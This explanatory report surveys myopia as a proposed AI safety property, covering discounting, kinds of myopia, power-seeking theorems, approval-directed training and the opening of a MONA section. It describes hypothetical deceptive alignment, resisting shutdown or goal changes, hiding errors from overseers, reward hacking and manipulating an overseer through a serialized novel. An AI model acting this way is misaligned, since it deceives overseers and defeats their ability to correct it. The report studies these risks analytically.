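# Kinds of myopia in AI agents and how well each withstands pressure towards long-term goals

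## What it means for an AI agent to be short-sighted

In AI safety research, myopia is any property that makes an agent take little or no account of what its actions lead to after some point, such as the end of the current step, question or day. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Researchers have proposed myopia as a safeguard because the behaviour they fear most from capable agents (gathering power, resisting shutdown, deceiving the people in charge) usually requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. The word covers several different properties, and an agent can have one of them without having the rest.

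One example is an agent that collects stamps over a day of eight hourly steps. At each step it can buy from a shop, bid in an auction or write to a dealer. After the last step, its trainers score it by the number of stamps it acquired that day. The terms for describing this set-up come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the standard definitions. Each number the agent receives as feedback is a *reward*. The collector's reward is 0 for the first seven steps and the day's count at the eighth. The *return* from an action combines the rewards that follow it, in the simplest case by adding them up. An *episode* is the stretch of activity whose rewards jointly determine how training reinforces the actions within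 it, such as one play of a game or, here, one day.

Many tasks have no last step, and then the sum of rewards may grow without limit. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The return from the action at step t becomes

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where R(t+1) is the reward that comes straight after the action. A reward k steps away therefore counts for γ to the power k−1 of its face value, as course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, put the rule. For the collector's first action of the day the reward is eight steps away. With γ at 0.9 that action earns credit for about 48% of the day's stamps. With γ at 0 it earns none, and only the last purchase before closing time counts for anything. "Myopic" is the slides' word for an agent with γ at 0.

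An agent's *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead over which it, or its training, optimises. The end of an episode cuts the horizon off sharply and a discount factor fades it out, but the effect is similar. In *Partial Agency* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski treats discounting as a "soft" episode boundary, since rewards far enough away matter so little that they might as well belong to another episode.

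In the textbook, each episode begins independently of how the last one ended, but what the stamp collector does one day affects the next. Suppose that an hour spent writing to a dealer brings 20 stamps tomorrow, while the same hour in a shop brings 2 stamps today. Trainers who reward each day separately will credit the 20 stamps to whatever the agent does tomorrow, so writing the letter will look 2 stamps worse than going to the shop. If they made the episode two days long, it would look 18 stamps better. The agent, the shop and the dealer are the same in both cases, so which habit training strengthens depends on how the trainers divide time into episodes.

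### Training, values and thought

Rewarding the collector day by day is *myopic training*, in which only feedback from the current step or a short window reinforces an action. The term describes how the agent is trained, which is distinct from what it values and from what it thinks about. A good deal of confusion in this literature comes from conflating the three.

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, 2021) uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. A collector trained only on daily rewards might value the stamps it has at tonight's count, stamps whenever they arrive, the score itself, or blue stamps in particular. If there are no dealers to write to during training, a collector that wants stamps tonight and one that wants stamps for ever will behave identically, and trainers who watch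 only behaviour cannot tell them apart. Similar gaps between what is rewarded and what is learned already occur in simple systems. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a medical image classifier that looked right on its training data but had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease.

An agent can also think further ahead than it cares about. A collector that cares only about tonight's count still has good reason to think about next month if news of next month's auction moves prices this afternoon. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) makes the same point with chess, where finding the best move now requires working out how the opponent will respond several moves later.

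When a textbook calls an agent with γ = 0 myopic, the word describes the objective given to the learning algorithm. Whether the trained network has the same objective is an open question. Xu and Hubinger say that myopic training may produce a myopic mind but does not guarantee one.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses "myopia" in another sense, which this report sets aside. It applies the word to the methods companies use to fit chatbots to human preferences. These methods rely heavily on ratings of single conversations, so they risk favouring instant gratification over people's long-term welfare. The paper treats this short-sightedness, which lies in the designers' choice of signal, as a fault to correct. This report covers myopia in the agent itself, which researchers have tried to produce deliberately.

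### Three kinds of myopia in the agent itself

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three properties of a model that people had been calling by one name.

An agent has *value myopia* if it places no value on anything after a certain time, though it may think about what happens then. For example, a stamp collector might want as many stamps as possible at tonight's count and be indifferent to every later count. It studies next month's auction calendar, forecasts how rival collectors will respond, and buys accordingly. It chooses its actions for their effects, but it values only their effects on tonight's count.

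*Cognitive myopia* is a limit on representation, in which the agent does not reason about the future beyond a certain point. For example, a stamp-collecting agent might value stamps whenever they arrive but have a world model that covers only the time until closing today. Within that period it plans normally, choosing actions by their expected consequences. It will never write to a dealer for stamps that would arrive tomorrow, because its model does not include tomorrow. With a better model it would start writing letters at once, because it already values later stamps.

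*Consequence-blindness* means that the agent chooses its output without regard to what that output will cause. The natural example is an imitator, which trainers show the records of an expert human collector and which at each step does whatever the expert would most probably have done. To do that well, it may have to reconstruct the expert's ten-year plan, so a consequence-blind agent can still reason about the long term. It could even prefer a world in which the albums are full in ten years' time, but this preference would not affect its output, because it does not choose outputs based on whether they would help to fill the albums.

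Informal definitions tend to blend these kinds of myopia. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query or task, without attempting to influence future outcomes. The value-myopic collector fits this description at the end of the day but not before, since at ten in the morning it is trying to influence what happens at four in the afternoon. Whether four in the afternoon counts as "the future" depends on the cut-off, so calling an agent myopic is not very informative unless one specifies both the kind of myopia and the cut-off.

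### Why anyone would want a myopic agent

Suppose the collector values stamps no matter when it gets them. Money, a warehouse, a fast computer and some influence over the post office would then be useful to it, whatever the details of its plan. Acquiring such things is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning a goal that is useful as a means to almost any end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that many if not all convergent instrumental goals count as power-seeking.

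Survival is also on the list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and extends the point to goal changes, because changing an agent's goal amounts to shutting it down and putting a different agent in its place. Shutdown and a goal change are therefore both losses from the standpoint of the agent's present goal. An agent that sees this has a reason to interfere with people who try to change its goal, and to hide whatever would prompt them to try.

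The main worry that made myopia attractive is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Suppose the collector secretly cares only about blue stamps. If it bought only those, its daily totals would fall and training would change its preference. If it buys every colour for now, it gets fewer blue stamps today but keeps its preference and can act on it after training. Hubinger (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, pointed out that this scheme requires the model to have something to gain from cooperating now and defecting later. A collector that values nothing after tonight would give up blue stamps and gain nothing in return. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the term only to systems that pursue a long-horizon goal different from what people want,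 know that it differs, and deliberately disempower humans to achieve it.

The same reasoning applies to the warehouse, which would take months to produce a net gain, but only partly to shutdown. The value-myopic collector loses nothing it cares about if it is switched off after the evening count, but if it is switched off at noon, it loses an afternoon's stamps. That gives it a small reason to resist, and only a few hours in which to act on it.

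How much protection myopia gives depends on its kind. According to the 2023 essay, cognitively myopic and consequence-blind models should not pursue anything for instrumental reasons, because a model that does not represent the far future cannot scheme for it, and a model that ignores the effects of its outputs has no use for resources or for staying switched on. The essay's claim about value myopia is weaker, because a value-myopic agent may have indirect reasons to serve a future it does not care about.

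Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a recent version of the argument. It considers agents that pursue whatever training selects for, and suggests that those which optimise the return on a single action might be less likely to attempt a takeover than those which optimise reward over a whole episode. The two kinds would usually behave alike, so the safer one would be just as useful.

All this assumes that far-sighted agents tend to seek power, which not everyone accepts, at least to a dangerous degree. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the theorems meant to prove it, most of which build on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2021, and argues that many of them do not clearly show that agents would pursue their goals to catastrophic lengths. If the sceptics are right, the problem that myopia is meant to solve is less common. That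 would affect how much ability is worth giving up for myopia, but not whether it works.

A more direct limit is that the argument covers only an agent's reasons to want resources, survival or a good disguise *for later use*. An agent can still want any of them for its own sake. A collector that likes controlling warehouses will take one this afternoon, however little it cares about tomorrow. The same limit applies to consequence-blindness, since a model that accurately imitates ambitious people will produce ambitious actions. Xu and Hubinger noted that for any sequence of actions, there is some myopic utility function that fits it, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. They doubted that the contrived cases would matter much in practice.

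However, means can become ends in at least one ordinary way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that training will reinforce habits such as acquiring resources, seeking influence and hiding bad behaviour from overseers. It gives flattery by chatbots as an example of influence-seeking that human feedback has already reinforced. Flattery wins approval within the conversation, so a short horizon does not discourage it. The same is true of *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. If the trainers count stamps with a camera, an agent can raise today's score by showing the camera the same stamp twice.

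An agent may also be able to do more within a short window than its designers expect. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Demski imagined an agent that cares only about the next second. It would use up everything on Earth in the first half of that second if doing so served its goal in the second half. The window must therefore be too short for the agent to do anything like this, and Demski asked how short is short enough. The answer depends on how fast the agent can act, which can vary.

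### How the word entered AI safety

Before safety researchers adopted the term, "myopic" had its textbook meaning of having a discount factor of 0. The earliest use in the safety researchers' sense seems to be in Hubinger's post of 22 August 2019. He was looking for a property that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model's internals, because checking behaviour alone would mean trying every possible input. He proposed that the agent consider only how best to answer the current question. He described how to construct such an agent by analogy with a *stop gradient*, and credited the analogy to Scott Garrabrant.

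A training algorithm uses the gradient to work out how to adjust each of a neural network's parameters to reduce the error. Programmers can block the gradient along a chosen path, so that the algorithm treats some quantity as fixed and never adjusts anything in order to change it. Hubinger imagined a model whose own search for good actions contained such a block, so that it could represent the world beyond the question it was answering without optimising that world. He thought this would prevent deceptive alignment but would not be enough for safety on its own.

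Demski took up the idea within weeks and broadened it. In *Partial Agency* he noted that Hubinger said "myopia", Garrabrant said "stop-gradients" and he himself said "directionality", and he suspected that all three terms described parts of one concept. His favourite example was belief. When a belief doesn't match the world, we want a predictor to change the belief and leave the world alone, although changing the world would reduce the error just as well. Such a predictor optimises through one channel and ignores another available one. An agent that used every channel would have what he called full agency. He admitted that the idea was probably confused.

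A later post in Demski's sequence of the same name, *Defining Myopia*, attempts a formal definition. Let f(n, i) be the weight that the agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. An ordinary far-sighted objective gives each reward the same weight for every decision. The objective is myopic if no such common set of weights exists, as when every decision counts only its own reward. Monday's collector and Tuesday's collector would then want different things from Monday's last hour. Demski saw at once that the definition admits a kind of meddling with the world that he had wanted to exclude. A forecaster might choose, among several forecasts, the one that will come true because it made it. It counts as myopic under the definition because it earns its reward immediately. When a reader complained of still not knowing what myopia meant, Demski replied some months later that he was inclined to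 think any definition was too hasty, including his own.

Myopia was still vaguely defined in 2021, when Xu and Hubinger wrote that it was unclear precisely what myopic cognition is. The split into values, cognition and consequences came two years later. Consequence-blindness is roughly the part of Demski's cluster that people kept missing when they discussed myopia in terms of time horizons.

### Four pressures towards the long term

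Demski also questioned whether partial agency can last. He wrote that he had long assumed engineers would have to defend it against an "immense pressure toward full agency", and that they would fail. On reflection he was less sure, because learning requires repeating a task with feedback each time, which divides experience into episodes and favours short-sighted strategies by default. "Pressure" in that passage covers at least four different things.

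One pressure towards long-term goals is selection by training. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so if it counts rewards beyond a single step or day, it favours far-sighted behaviour. The period it counts may be longer than anyone intended if there is an *outer loop*, meaning any process that selects or adjusts trained models based on their performance over many episodes. For example, developers run an outer loop if they train a hundred stamp-collecting agents on daily rewards and keep the ten with the best annual totals.

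Even when an agent is scored strictly day by day, the way its goals generalise beyond training can push it towards long-term ones. Training determines what the agent does in the situations it encountered, but several goals may fit that behaviour equally well, such as "stamps" and "stamps before six o'clock today". Which goal the agent pursues in new situations depends on what kind of goal the learning process tends to form. It may also depend on whether a long-term goal would lead the agent to behave better in training, as it would in deceptive alignment.

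After training ends, an agent's own reasoning can still change how it acts. A collector that cares only about tonight's count might reason that yesterday's collector was nearly a copy of itself and will have reasoned the same way, and that it does better if collectors in general leave something for their successors. Xu and Hubinger's paper is largely about arguments like this, which can change what an agent does without changing its values.

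Developers' demand for long-range work is another source of pressure towards long-term goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* predicts that people will choose to create increasingly agentic systems as capabilities advance. The 2023 essay predicts that cognitive myopia would be a significant handicap, because so many tasks require some planning, and suggests that pure imitation may lose out in practice to reinforcement learning. The length of task that a system can complete measures its ability, not how much it cares about the future. But a customer who wants a complete set of Victorian penny reds by next summer will look for an agent that can deliver it, and may not ask how far ahead it cares.

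## Agents that discount future reward

A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes an agent short-sighted to some degree, because later rewards count for less but still count. If training has worked as intended and the agent itself values the discounted return, it has something close to value myopia, except that its concern for the future decreases gradually rather than stopping altogether, as a strictly value-myopic agent's would.

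The weights on successive rewards (1, γ, γ² and so on) add up to 1/(1−γ), and a common rule of thumb treats this sum as the agent's effective horizon. It is 2 steps when γ is 0.5, 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. Programs that plan by exploring a tree of possible moves usually convert γ into a search depth this way, according to *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015). But the weights shrink gradually and don't drop to zero at the horizon. When γ is 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the first ten rewards.

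### How size and speed overcome a discount

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 values 10 units of reward k steps from now at 10 × 0.9^k units today. That is 1.09 if k is 21 and 0.98 if k is 22, so the agent will wait up to 21 steps for the 10 units rather than take 1 unit now. This is about twice its nominal horizon of 10 steps. It will wait up to 65 steps for 1,000 units and 131 for a million, or about 22 more steps for each tenfold increase in the reward. If the agent can invest in something that grows by more than about 11% a step, it will prefer to keep investing for as long as the growth lasts.

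Designers can limit this by capping the reward. If the agent can earn at most 1 unit per step, an endless run of perfect steps starting k steps from now is also worth 10 × 0.9^k. No future that begins more than 21 steps away could outweigh the loss of a whole unit today. A more distant future could still outweigh a smaller loss, but for a hundredth of a unit the limit is again 65 steps.

A cap on reward doesn't stop an agent from pursuing a distant reward once it can reach that reward faster. Suppose that the only route to the 10 units takes 40 steps. The 10 units are then worth about 0.15 today, so the agent takes the 1 unit on offer. A more able version of the same agent finds a route that takes 15 steps, which raises the value of the 10 units to about 2.06, and the agent pursues them. It still discounts with a γ of 0.9, which had ruled out the longer plan only because the agent was slow.

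The designers would have to lower γ below about 0.86 to make the 15-step route unattractive again, and lower it further after the next improvement. Each cut also rules out some useful work, because the discount depends only on how long a reward takes to arrive. If cornering the stamp market and finishing a customer's album take equally long and yield equal reward, the agent will pursue both or neither.

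An agent with γ = 0, or with a hard cut-off such as the end of an episode in a boxed design, ignores even a large reward if it falls beyond that limit. But a more capable agent can find faster ways to reach the reward. If the cut-off is 20 steps away, the agent ignores a reward that takes 40 steps to reach, but pursues it if it finds a 15-step route. This is less likely to happen with γ = 0, because the agent would have to reach the reward in a single step.

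### Agents that change their plans

The shape of an agent's discount also determines whether it will stick to its plans. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over the years ahead and can revise the plan at any time. He assumed that the weight on a future date depends on how far away it is. He showed that the person will stick to the plan only if the weight shrinks at a constant rate, as in exponential discounting, where each further step multiplies it by the same γ. The weight on 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same whether the person decides in 1956 or in 1957.

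Economists often describe human impatience with a hyperbolic discount instead, which gives a reward n days away a weight of 1/(1+κn), where κ sets the steepness. With κ = 1, an agent choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days values them at 3.23 and 3.44, so it plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110, still a day away, is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that many people report the same reversal.

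Lattimore and Hutter extended Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes as they age. Such an agent is time-consistent, meaning that it keeps its plans in every environment, exactly when the weights it gives future rewards at each later step are its original weights multiplied by a single positive number. An agent that cares about everything up to a fixed date and nothing afterwards meets this condition. An agent that always cares about only the next H steps is time-inconsistent because its window moves, so its later choices can undermine its earlier plans.

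In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward now or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on with each step of waiting. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. One step later it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it continues this way forever without collecting anything. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter add that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom run into serious trouble of this kind. They also proved that small departures from consistency cause only small losses.

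According to Strotz, an agent that foresees its own change of mind can either bind its later self, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it, or settle for the best plan that its later self will follow. Lattimore and Hutter analyse the second option as a game between the agent's successive selves. In one of their cases, the agent can take a reward worth 8 to it at once, or start on a plan worth 9 that its next self will abandon, leaving only 5. The agent should take the 8 if it cannot bind its next self, so being able to do so is worth up to 1 unit to it.

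People bind their later selves with savings plans and contracts. An AI agent that can edit its own code, or write instructions for its next session, may be able to do this more thoroughly. What it would bind its later selves to do depends on how it discounts future reward. The hyperbolic agent above wants to avoid taking the $100 on day 30, so it would make its later self more patient. Strotz noticed this in people too. When someone makes a commitment covering only distant dates, the flatter part of the discount curve governs the decision. An agent could therefore look reassuringly impatient in every immediate choice while tying its later selves to long-term plans. The agent with the two-step window, by contrast, would bind its next self only to take the 2/3.

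Time consistency removes that motive but doesn't keep the horizon short. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a discount that weights the reward at step t of the agent's life by t^(−β), with β greater than 1. The agent sticks to its plans, but its effective horizon grows with age. If β is 2, a reward loses half its weight after about 4 steps of delay when the agent is 10 steps old, and about 414 steps when it is 1,000 steps old.

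Even a constant γ is less secure if it stands for a risk of death. Lattimore and Hutter mention a standard justification for discounting at a constant rate, that the agent has a probability of 1−γ of dying at each step (10% at γ = 0.9) and cares about nothing after its death. An agent that discounts for this reason could lengthen its own horizon by making itself harder to switch off, while an agent that simply values later rewards less could not.

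### Why short horizons can improve performance

A short horizon sometimes improves an agent's performance, even by a far-sighted standard. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor used to judge performance, which they fix at 0.99 in their experiments, from the one the agent uses when planning. An agent with a perfect model of its world should use the same value for both, but an agent that has estimated its model from limited data often does better if it plans with a lower value.

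They explain this as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents of its data for real patterns. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its beliefs about what happens next cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies (complete rules for choosing actions) could be the best one, depending on how the world works. For a world with 10 states and 2 actions, their theorem gives one such policy when γ is 0 and at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them looks best by luck.

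Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The first part is the cost of ignoring later rewards that matter, and it falls to zero as the planning γ approaches the true one:

(γ_true − γ) / ((1 − γ_true)(1 − γ)) × R_max

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The second part is the cost of planning with a faulty model. It rises with γ and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The best γ lies somewhere in between and moves upwards as data accumulate.

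To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds and gave their planner between 5 and 50 short records of experience in each. On average, the best planning γ stayed well below 0.99 but rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in the RockSample benchmark, where the planner had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. The planner earned the most reward at moderate search depths, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

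Newer systems still face this trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) presents an agent that learns a model of its environment and replans at every step. On four control tasks, its best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Extending the horizon to 20 steps made performance on three of the tasks between 8.8% and 85.8% worse than at the normal setting of 6, because prediction errors compounded.

Developers who shorten an agent's horizon for this reason still want good long-run results, and they will lengthen it again once the model can support it. This may happen without a deliberate decision. Jiang and colleagues found that cross-validation, a routine method of tuning settings on held-out data, picks a suitable γ for each amount of data, so γ will tend to rise as data accumulate. Improvement need not be steady, though, because a longer horizon requires accuracy over many steps, which better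 one-step predictions don't guarantee. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on one navigation task, and the version with the best one-step predictions was the worst long-range planner. As agents become more accurate over many steps, the performance argument for short horizons weakens, and anyone who wants a low γ for safety will have to accept worse performance.

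### What the power-seeking theorems say about γ

The best-known theorems on power-seeking treat the discount factor as a variable. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, which are model worlds with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them after each action. They define an agent's power in a state, roughly, as how well it could do from there on average across many possible reward functions, and they ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. To define "most", they consider any assignment of rewards to states and every possible way of shuffling those rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if it is the better choice in at least as many of the shuffles.

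Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. If the futures available after one action include an exact copy of those available after another, the first action tends to be optimal and power-seeking, given some further conditions on how the agent can reach those futures. In their main example, going right leads to more options than going left. When γ is 0 and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the two directions are equally likely to be best, because only the next state matters. At any γ strictly between 0 and 1, going right is optimal for more reward functions. In such worlds, a steep discount weakens the tendency but doesn't reverse it. However, the copy has to match step for step, and they say the required symmetries are hard to satisfy.

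Their result about shutdown covers many more environments but assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. The agent's choice then depends only on the reward where it ends up, not on rewards along the way. Suppose the stamp collector can end up switched off, in the shop for good or at the auction for good. There are 6 ways to assign three different rewards to these states, and being switched off gets the highest reward in 2 of them. If there were a thousand other places to end up, it would get the highest reward in only 1 of every 1,001 arrangements. For most reward functions, then, the best policy avoids shutdown.

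When γ is below 1, the steps before the agent reaches an outcome also affect its choice. Suppose shutdown yields 0.5 per step from now on, while the auction yields 1 per step after two steps that yield nothing. The auction is better if γ² is greater than 0.5, so a collector with γ = 0.9 stays on and one with γ = 0.6 accepts shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved that an action which strictly gains power at γ = 1 also gains it when γ is close enough to 1. They left open how often such actions are optimal at those values of γ. They conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The proofs concern optimal policies in worlds the agent can fully observe, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Designers also choose reward functions with some care, so a count over all possible shuffles may be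 a poor guide to the ones they pick.

None of this establishes a value of γ below which an agent is safe regardless of its reward function. Jiang and colleagues note that any policy can be optimal at any γ if the rewards can be chosen freely.

### Do language models discount?

Language models have no γ to look up for their answers to questions about money, so researchers have tried to infer one by offering them hypothetical choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defends this method on the grounds that a forced choice between two options separates preference from planning and effort. It also produces a one-token answer, which makes it easier to trace the choice to activity inside the network.

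*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that each model valued the same as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, but an exponential one did not. The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But its main analysis leaves out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so it cannot show that discounting is typical.

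*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found much less consistency in models' choices. The models chose between a sum today and a later payment of about $25, $55 or $85, with varying delays and premiums for waiting. A consistent discounter should choose the later payment more often as the premium rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models did not show this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. The two papers used different models and stakes, so their results don't flatly contradict each other, but together they give little support for assigning a discount rate to language models in general.

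In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. If these choices are taken literally and the discount rate is constant, a dollar a year away is worth between about 2 and 6 cents now. When the researchers asked why it had switched, the model referred to how humans value rewards and to hyperbolic discounting. That explanation may not describe how it chose, but it suggests that the model could have been reproducing what it had read about human impatience, since it would neither receive the money nor wait for it.

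Choices like these can show whether a model's answers are consistent enough to fit a discount curve, and whether they stay the same when the wording or context changes, which is useful to know if people ask the model for advice about saving. They cannot show whether the model, acting as an agent, would accept a loss now for a later goal of its own. A model might give impatient answers and still carry out a month-long plan. Researchers have gathered more direct evidence in small gridworlds by training agents to optimise over different horizons and observing what they do.

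## Agents rewarded one step at a time on an overseer's forecast

At γ = 0 the stamp collector never learns to write to the dealer, because sending a letter brings no reward that day. Without lengthening the collector's horizon, an overseer can change this by forecasting what the letter will bring and giving the collector that much reward immediately. If she expects 20 stamps tomorrow, the collector gets a reward of 20 today for writing, which is more than the 2 it would get for stamps from the shop. Reward based on a forecast of an action's future usefulness, given before the outcome is known, is called *non-myopic approval*.

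The training is still myopic, since nothing that happens tomorrow affects how strongly it reinforces today's letter. But the trained collector may carry out plans that run for weeks, as long as the overseer sees how each step helps. Supporters of the method hope the collector will learn only such plans. Critics think any forecast good enough to train a capable agent will bring back the long-term scheming that myopia was meant to prevent.

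### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to 2014, when AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an online copy of his essay, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent chooses actions for their consequences, but consequences matter to Arthur only to the extent that they would affect Hugh's rating.

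This makes Arthur weaker than he could be. In chess, for example, he makes the moves that Hugh would think good, so he can't play better than Hugh can judge. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving both together. According to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, his research programme of the 2010s was based on the intuition that such agents are possible and would not lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors would not want them to. It was also based on a family of algorithms for building them, called iterated distillation and amplification.

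In return for the lost ability, Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is feeling apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur will do sloppy work, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from the people who could correct it. Arbital's *Act based agents* makes the related point that even the vaguest understanding of human beings is enough for an agent to guess that a user would not approve of being killed.

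Arthur can affect his rating by choosing an action that Hugh rates highly, or by doing something to Hugh that changes the ratings. Christiano's design counts only the first effect, which requires Hugh to also rate actions that Arthur did not take. But an agent trained in the ordinary way on whatever ratings Hugh enters will learn to persuade or mislead Hugh if that raises its score within the step.

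### The dispute of 2020

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that training on approval makes training much harder for the overseer and adds little safety. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol, could learn from a reward based only on who won. Training it on approval would have required someone who could judge each move as the program made it, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. The same problem arises in simpler tasks, such as sending an email. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the agent later, when a friendly reply arrives, but an overseer giving approval has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

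For the claim about safety, Ngo used a piece of algebra. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in situation s. Whatever M is, there is an ordinary reward function for which M is exactly the best achievable discounted return:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the overseer gives 18 for writing the letter and 20 for opening the parcel that arrives the next day, after which nothing more happens. The formula turns these into a reward of 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 for the letter and 20 for the parcel, which is how trainers would reward a far-sighted collector. The two schemes make the same actions best, so the same kinds of thinking do well under both. If it helps a far-sighted collector to work out what dealers will do next month, it also helps a collector that is trying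 to guess what the overseer will approve. Myopic training therefore gives no assurance of cognitive myopia.

Ngo thought that power-seeking would return in the same way. An overseer who wants a competent agent has to approve of actions to the extent that they lead to valuable results, and gaining money and influence does. She can make exceptions for power she doesn't want the agent to have, but a designer who can recognise those cases could equally well penalise them in a reward function.

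He also thought that overseers would remain open to manipulation. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda for AI. No single paragraph could sway the overseer, but to judge the first one she has to predict where the book is going, and if she predicts it in enough detail she has more or less read the propaganda. If it works on her, she rates the first paragraph more highly and reinforces the planning behind it. A vaguer forecast would protect her, but Ngo doubted that it could train a capable agent. An overseer who wants a rocket has to foresee, months ahead, which nuts and bolts it will need. He thought engineering generally tolerates less imprecision than persuasion, so a forecast detailed enough for building rockets could also manipulate her.

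Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the main experimental paper on this method, agreed that myopic training needn't lead to myopic thinking and did not count myopic thinking among the method's benefits. He defended the method because a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe the best available outcome, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat-racing agent whose reward function led it to drive round in circles. A person approving each move would not have approved of the circling. Likewise, an overseer who wants berries will disapprove when the agent tries to take over the world to get more of them. When an action takes a century to play out, someone has to forecast its results, and Shah did not want to leave that to an agent whose idea of a good outcome nobody could trust.

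Whether small errors in approval stay small depends on whether they are independent. Alexander Turner argued that many roughly independent judgements would have to fit together before approval rewarded a dangerous plan. Ngo denied that the judgements were independent, since the same overseer makes all of them with the same goal in mind. A mistaken belief about what leads to that goal will bias every rating in the same direction. Abram Demski made a similar distinction for overseers who build their answers out of other answers. He argued that independent errors do little harm, but one wrong conclusion about human values can spread through everything that depends on it.

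By the end, Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that they differed over whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, as long as the overseer is more capable than the agent. Amplification and debate, two proposals for using AI systems to strengthen a human judge, are meant to give the overseer that advantage. Ngo expected that in practice overseers would predict an outcome and score it, in which case he saw little reason not to wait and look at the actual outcome.

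To get around the argument about manipulation, Evan Hubinger proposed that the overseer answer each question herself and that training score the agent only on how close its answer comes to hers. His overseer was HCH, a thought experiment in which a human answers questions with the help of simulated copies of herself, who can consult further copies in turn. She may think hard about the consequences of her own answer, but she never assesses the consequences of the agent's. A manipulative answer therefore earns credit only if she would have given it, and an agent that did nothing but match her answers would be consequence-blind.

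Demski replied that calling this myopia was misleading, because a myopic imitator of a far-sighted agent does whatever the far-sighted agent does. Hubinger answered that the two differ internally and can also behave differently, because an imitator reproduces the original's pointless quirks, which an agent pursuing the reward for itself would drop. Ngo accepted that his argument about manipulation did not apply to pure imitation, but he didn't expect pure imitation to compete with other methods.

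### How MONA works

Five years later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned approval into a practical training method in *MONA* (2025) and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. A step here is whatever the agent does before it next gets a reward or a response it could react to, such as one turn of a conversation.

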